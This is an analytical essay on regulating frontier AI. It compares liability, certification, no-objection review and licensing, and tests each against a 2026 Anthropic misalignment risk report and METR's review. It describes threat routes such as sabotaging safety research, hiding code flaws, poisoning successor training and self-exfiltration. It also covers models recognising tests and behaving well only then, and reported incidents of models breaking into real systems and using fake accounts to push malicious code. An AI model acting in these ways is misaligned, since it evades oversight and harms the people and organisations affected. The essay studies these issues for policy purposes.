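If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have good reason to make their products safe without any review. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), liability lets each company choose suitable precautions because it knows more than the regulator about the risks of its own products, while the regulator has to set a single standard for all companies. But companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or could not pay the damages.

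Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and its model could do $1 trillion of damage. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of being sued, it will act as if the damage were $25 billion, or 2.5 percent of the true figure. Shavell shows that regulation is better than liability when this gap is large enough, or when companies pose similar risks, so that one standard suits them all. When the gap is smaller, it is usually best to use both. The safety standard can then be somewhat lower, because companies with riskier products take extra care to avoid lawsuits.

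PIP illustrates both weaknesses of liability. Nobody sued while the fraud was hidden, and the company had no money left once it came out. A frontier developer is much richer, but the damage from the catastrophes that AI laws address could exceed any company's assets. *Certified Safe* adds that liability is not enough when a company can't foresee the harm. Shavell's argument supports some form of safety regulation for such risks, but it does not show that the regulation has to be a licence. A no-objection rule with strict safety standards would also satisfy the argument, if the regulator could enforce those standards.

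Courts make mistakes too. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful innovation, so clear safety standards set in advance can increase it, and that companies meeting those standards should sometimes be immune from lawsuits. Ball's plan for private certifiers similarly offers AI developers legal protection in exchange for meeting standards. The public benefits only if the standards are good, because a weak certificate would remove the threat of lawsuits without putting much in its place.

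Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, combine testing before release, withdrawal afterwards and liability in one model. They conclude that approval standards should be lenient for products whose benefits go mostly to people other than the maker, because a strict standard would discourage companies from testing them and the regulator can withdraw any that turn out badly. AI developers could fairly claim that their models might bring such benefits, for example new medicines. But the argument is much weaker for publishing a model's weights, because published weights can't be reliably withdrawn.

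Approval times also differ between industries. Drugs take an average of twelve years from the first laboratory and animal tests to approval, and medical devices take three to seven. The Boeing 737 MAX was tested for less than two years. Henry and colleagues suggest that aircraft makers face lighter review partly because they have more to fear from lawsuits. Boeing had far more money than PIP and strong reason to expect lawsuits, but two of the aircraft still crashed, so the threat of damages did not make up for what the certifiers had missed.

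## How an AI safety case would fare under each design

In its 186-page *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its AI models was low as of 15 July. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument two months later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some of the rules that governments apply to food, chemicals and drugs would let a model with that assessment stay in use, and others would not.

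### The parts of a safety case

Engineers build a safety case from the top down. They make a top claim about a specified system, in a specified use and setting, and break it into sub-claims that would together make it true. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. The engineers also list their assumptions, the things they rely on without proving. Anthropic's case has all these parts:

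| Part | Anthropic's case of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| System and use | The models it had by 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", in use by staff and, for released models, customers |
| Top claim | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low |
| Sub-claims | Eight, including that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of harm |
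| Evidence | Tests of the models and of the systems that monitor them, experience with earlier models, experiments in training models to misbehave |
| An assumption | Models trained in similar ways behave in similar ways |

A safety case can easily leave out the argument linking its evidence to its claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI safety case template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. An argument would have to explain, for example, why a model that fails a set of hacking tests would also fail with better tools or more attempts.

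Anthropic considers eight routes to disaster. A model could, for example, deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code, tamper with the data that trains its successors or copy itself to outside computers. One sub-claim, that this list is good enough, is hard to support with anything more than careful thought. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic roughly combines how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

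The safety case depends heavily on its sub-claim about covert capabilities, a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight its developer relies on. Anthropic has not seen severe, widespread misalignment in its models and infers that it is very unlikely. That inference is sound only if the models could not have hidden such misalignment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if models can't hide misbehaviour, there is a 2 percent chance of a serious undiscovered problem and a 30 percent chance that safeguards would miss it, so the risk is 0.6 percent. If models can hide misbehaviour, those chances are 10 and 80 percent, so the risk is 8 percent. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that models can't hide misbehaviour should put the overall risk at about 1.3 percent. About 60 percent of that risk comes from the possibility that they can, so a reviewer with little time should examine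 that possibility first.

### From sketches to company risk reports

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Two papers brought the method to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy and would not try, or, for future systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, sets out what a case should contain and how companies and governments could use one.

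Researchers followed these papers with templates and sketches, mostly for hypothetical systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) applied similar reasoning to models that the company was already selling. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

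Later reviews were less favourable. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated AI research. In August the company raised its separate rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

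In Clymer's terms, the August case combines arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness. METR's reviewers accepted its conclusion mainly because of the inability argument, which is usually the easiest of the three to test but weakens as models become more capable.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because test planes don't crash. Much of the AI literature instead argues that a finished model is safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it.

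The criticism is fair, though AI developers have a partial excuse. An engineer can design a wing to bear a known load, but a developer has to train a model and then find out what it learned. Anthropic's August case does discuss whether its training methods could have produced hidden misalignment, so it relies on more than final tests.

### Oil platforms, chemical plants and the Nimrod

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. He recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation to a regulator.

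Since the 1990s, nobody may operate an oil or gas installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must also submit important changes for acceptance and review the whole case at least every five years. By accepting a case, the regulator endorses the operator's plan for controlling hazards but doesn't guarantee the result. This is licensing, although it gives the operator more freedom over how to make the installation safe than detailed rules would.

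Large chemical plants and fuel depots on land follow a different rule. Their operators send a safety report to the authorities, who examine it but don't accept or approve it. The authorities tell the operator their conclusions and must prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient. A new site normally has to wait for those conclusions. An existing chemical plant can keep running if the authorities find its report unconvincing but can't identify a serious deficiency, whereas an oil platform in the same position could not start.

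Examination did not prevent the accident at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London that was subject to the onshore rule. In December 2005 a gauge stuck, a safety switch failed and a petrol tank overflowed. The explosion injured 43 people. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since acceptance became compulsory, but such disasters were rare before then too. Platforms and depots also differ so much that comparing their records can't show whether formal acceptance reduces accidents.

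The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which BAE Systems had largely prepared.

In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" when it presented the Nimrod aircraft's safety case as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

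An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that models are safe because none has yet caused a catastrophe. Anthropic counts its experience with earlier models as evidence, but it also lists ways its conclusion could be wrong.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues suggested that an AI regulator read both a safety case and a risk case, with someone other than the developer arguing that the model is dangerous. Safety engineers may dislike combining the two, but someone assigned to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous would at least have had to look at the reports.

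### Anthropic's case under five rules

Under self-certification, Anthropic would only have to convince itself. This is close to what happened, since no law required an outsider to accept its argument. The company openly listed four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also published Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is an even less independent reviewer than a panel hand-picked by a food company.

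METR's October review resembles voluntary consultation, although METR is a private body. Anthropic agreed to the review but kept the right to veto it or redact any part. Anthropic used neither right, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The reviewers' doubts had no legal effect on the models.

Voluntary review can still improve a safety case. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. About three weeks later Anthropic sent METR a revised version, and METR reviewed that too. But a developer that disliked the questions could have withdrawn from the review, as Impossible Foods did with its first GRAS notice.

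With a paid certifier, the result would depend on the wording of the standard and on who applied it. Under FRONTIER's July text, an independent verification organisation would assess whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lenient organisation could pass a model because its risk is low and its benefits are large. A strict one could fail the same model on the grounds that the risk is low mainly because of what the model can't yet do, not because of the precautions. The text allows both readings, and the developer would choose which organisation to hire.

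The independence of evaluators is already in dispute without such a law. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's October review shows that it will criticise Anthropic in public, but nobody knows whether a more independent reviewer would have been harsher.

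Under compulsory no-objection review, the deadline would have passed before METR's review appeared. If Anthropic had submitted its case on 14 August and the law allowed 30 days, the deadline would have been 13 September. METR published its review on 20 October, 67 days after the report. The reviewers might have worked faster under a deadline, although they described even this review as "relatively lightweight".

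With 90 days, the reviewers would have finished in time, and the outcome would depend on the permitted grounds for objecting. Under a law like the 1938 drug act, the regulator could object because the evidence was inadequate, so METR's criticism would be enough. But a reviewer whose best guess is that the risk is low could not meet the "more likely than not" test that House Republicans have proposed for new chemicals.

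A licensing regulator that shared METR's view could refuse permission because Anthropic had not proved its case, but it would then be withholding a useful model that it thought probably posed little risk. It might prefer a narrow licence, such as one that allowed current uses for three months and required the developer to report any sudden gain in ability. If the law required developers to confidently rule out misalignment, perhaps nobody could meet that standard for any frontier model, and licensing would amount to a ban.

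### How much proof the law requires

METR concluded that the risk is probably low, but that the report is not enough to be confident of that. A law that requires only that the risk is probably low would allow the model, while a law that requires confidence would block it.

Suppose a reviewer has read everything and is 85 percent sure (an invented figure, not METR's) that a model's risk is below the legal limit.

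| What the law requires | Confidence needed for the model to stay in use | Result at 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Government must show that the risk is probably above the limit | 50 percent | In use |
| Government needs only a reasonable suspicion, say a 10 percent chance that the risk is above the limit | 90 percent | Stopped |
| Developer must show that the risk is probably below the limit | 50 percent | In use |
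| Developer must show this with 95 percent confidence | 95 percent | Stopped |

In this example, the standard of proof matters more than who bears the burden. A bill that puts the burden on developers may sound strict but still allow the model's release, while a bill that requires the government to prove only a little can block it.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when reviewers have too little information to quantify the risk, because then neither side can prove its case.

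### Disagreement among experts and private evidence

An offshore inspector can compare a platform's gas detectors with established engineering practice, but AI reviewers have no comparable consensus for judging a safety case. Anthropic's case would probably fail the GRAS test of general recognition among experts, because METR had the full internal report and still found it inadequate.

Experts can also agree on what a model did but disagree about what it means. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the error rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of complaints by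 the critic Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the error fully explains the incidents, the remedy is better test equipment, but if a well-aligned model should have noticed that the targets were real and stopped, the incidents count against the safety case itself.

The public also sees less of the evidence than reviewers do. METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

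Something similar happened with the part of the August report about automated AI research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from its pace before AI helped, as a warning threshold. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that it seemed "plausible" that it had exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure but more reassuring than the private one.

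Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a monitoring system would help attackers avoid it, and a future model might also learn to avoid it if the account got into its training data. Reviewers can reduce the problems secrecy causes by stating whether the hidden material affected their conclusions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In the review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

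### Tests that a model may recognise

METR warned in its review of the February report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. This effect can be large. Suppose that 5 percent of models have a serious hidden problem, that a test exposes the problem 90 percent of the time, and that sound models always pass. A clean result then lowers the chance of a problem from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Now suppose that a flawed model recognises the test 80 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 18 percent of flawed models, and a clean result lowers the chance of a problem only to about 4 percent. A regulator that required a chance below 1 percent could rely on the clean result only if it knew that the model had not recognised the test.

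The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

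These runs lacked the protections that ordinary customers' models have, so a rate of one in five is weak evidence about everyday use. But nobody had connected the model to the internet by mistake, so the British runs are harder to explain away than the four earlier incidents. Newer models behaved better in similar tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A safety case could count better training as evidence, but the improved results would be nearly useless if the models behaved better because they knew about the evaluation.

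### New evidence and new models

The institute published its findings on 4 August, ten days before Anthropic's report. Anthropic had not yet analysed the records of those runs, and it published its analysis on 23 October, three days after METR's review. Jurkovic and colleagues had based their review only on the internal report, so they could not consider the analysis.

Anthropic had also missed one of the four earlier break-ins. It first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it came across a set the search had overlooked, which contained the fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic ran it only after discovering the gap while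 preparing evidence for an outsider.

Even a description of a safeguard can be wrong. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover these contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. That same month, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the document to say that attackers working for the company had tested only one key part of its monitoring system. A reviewer who relied on the original wording would have thought the test was broader than it was.

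The models change too. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so by the time METR's review appeared, many customers could use a model that the review did not cover. A regulator could require a new case for every release, but it would then be reading cases constantly. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic instead argued that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope. This saves work if the scope depends on measurable abilities, though someone has to check that a new model falls within it.

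Offshore operators have a similar duty to submit important changes, but a platform's equipment changes slowly enough for a five-year review to be useful. An AI safety case that relies on the model being unable to cause serious harm may be out of date in months.

### Use inside the company before release

A rule that applies only at public release would not have covered Anthropic's Model 2. The company had no plans to release the model, but its staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Thalidomide similarly reached American patients through trials in the early 1960s, although it had not been cleared for sale.

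Several of the disasters in Anthropic's safety case would start inside the company, where a model can affect safety research or the training of its successors. The company argues that it would probably catch most attempts by a misaligned model to do this, because the model would have to try more than once and would eventually do so where monitors could see it. That argument depends on how much the monitors cover, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

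Calvin also complained that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when risks change quickly, but a regulator can't enforce a commitment the company hasn't made.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without waiting for a release, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In June, METR (2026) considered regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a review of each model at release. Regular assessments would catch a model like Model 2 and spread the work more evenly. They could still miss a dangerous model that the company began using just after an assessment ended, so they would work best alongside a duty to report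 new internal models.

### What a reviewer's letter should state

If a government reviewer had reached METR's conclusions and written only that it had "no further questions", newspapers would probably have reported that the government had approved the models. That happened with the FDA's letter on the purple tomato. A more useful letter about the July models could contain the following:

| Item | What the letter could state |
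|---|---|
| Version | Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July 2026, with the safeguards then in place |
| Use | The internal and customer uses that Anthropic described; not use with safeguards off |
| Evidence seen | Anthropic's internal report only; the reviewer did not test the models or read records of their activity |
| Finding | The risk is probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited; the evidence is not enough to rule out misalignment confidently |
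| Expiry | After 90 days, or when a more capable model comes into use, whichever is sooner |
| Grounds for reopening | A serious incident, a safeguard that did not work as described, a sudden gain in ability, or a correction to the evidence |

The letter has to identify the version by more than the model's name. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in June, it kept the name but added a new filter that changed what users could get from the model. For a model whose weights will stay fixed, the letter could include a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone with a copy could check that it matched the one under review. This would make a substitution like PIP's switch of gels easier to catch.

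When a no-objection letter expires should depend on why the model was judged safe. If the model seems safe because it can't carry out an attack, the letter should lapse when a more capable model replaces it, or when better tools make the same model more dangerous. A letter based on well-tested controls could last longer, provided the controls stay in place. A fixed expiry date is not enough by itself, because a developer may make several large changes within 90 days.

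The reviewer can act on grounds for reopening only if it learns of them. The letter should therefore specify which events the developer must report, how quickly, and what happens to the model in the meantime. Under a licence, the regulator could suspend permission while it looked at the new evidence, but under voluntary consultation it could only withdraw its letter and publish its reasons.

Developers and officials may both object to such a detailed letter. A list of what the reviewer did not see might help a plaintiff in court or show an attacker where to look, and a specific letter takes longer to write than the three short paragraphs the FDA sent Monsanto about its corn. Reviewers can put sensitive details in a confidential annex and state publicly that the annex exists. The extra time is harder to avoid, but a competent reviewer has to establish most of what the letter records anyway.

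Even a short letter would have been an improvement in July 2026, when the only public sign that officials had finished with GPT-5.6 was an anonymous remark. The reviewer should also keep a public register of its letters and mark any that have expired or that it has withdrawn. Otherwise a customer could find an old letter on a developer's website and assume it covers the model now on sale.
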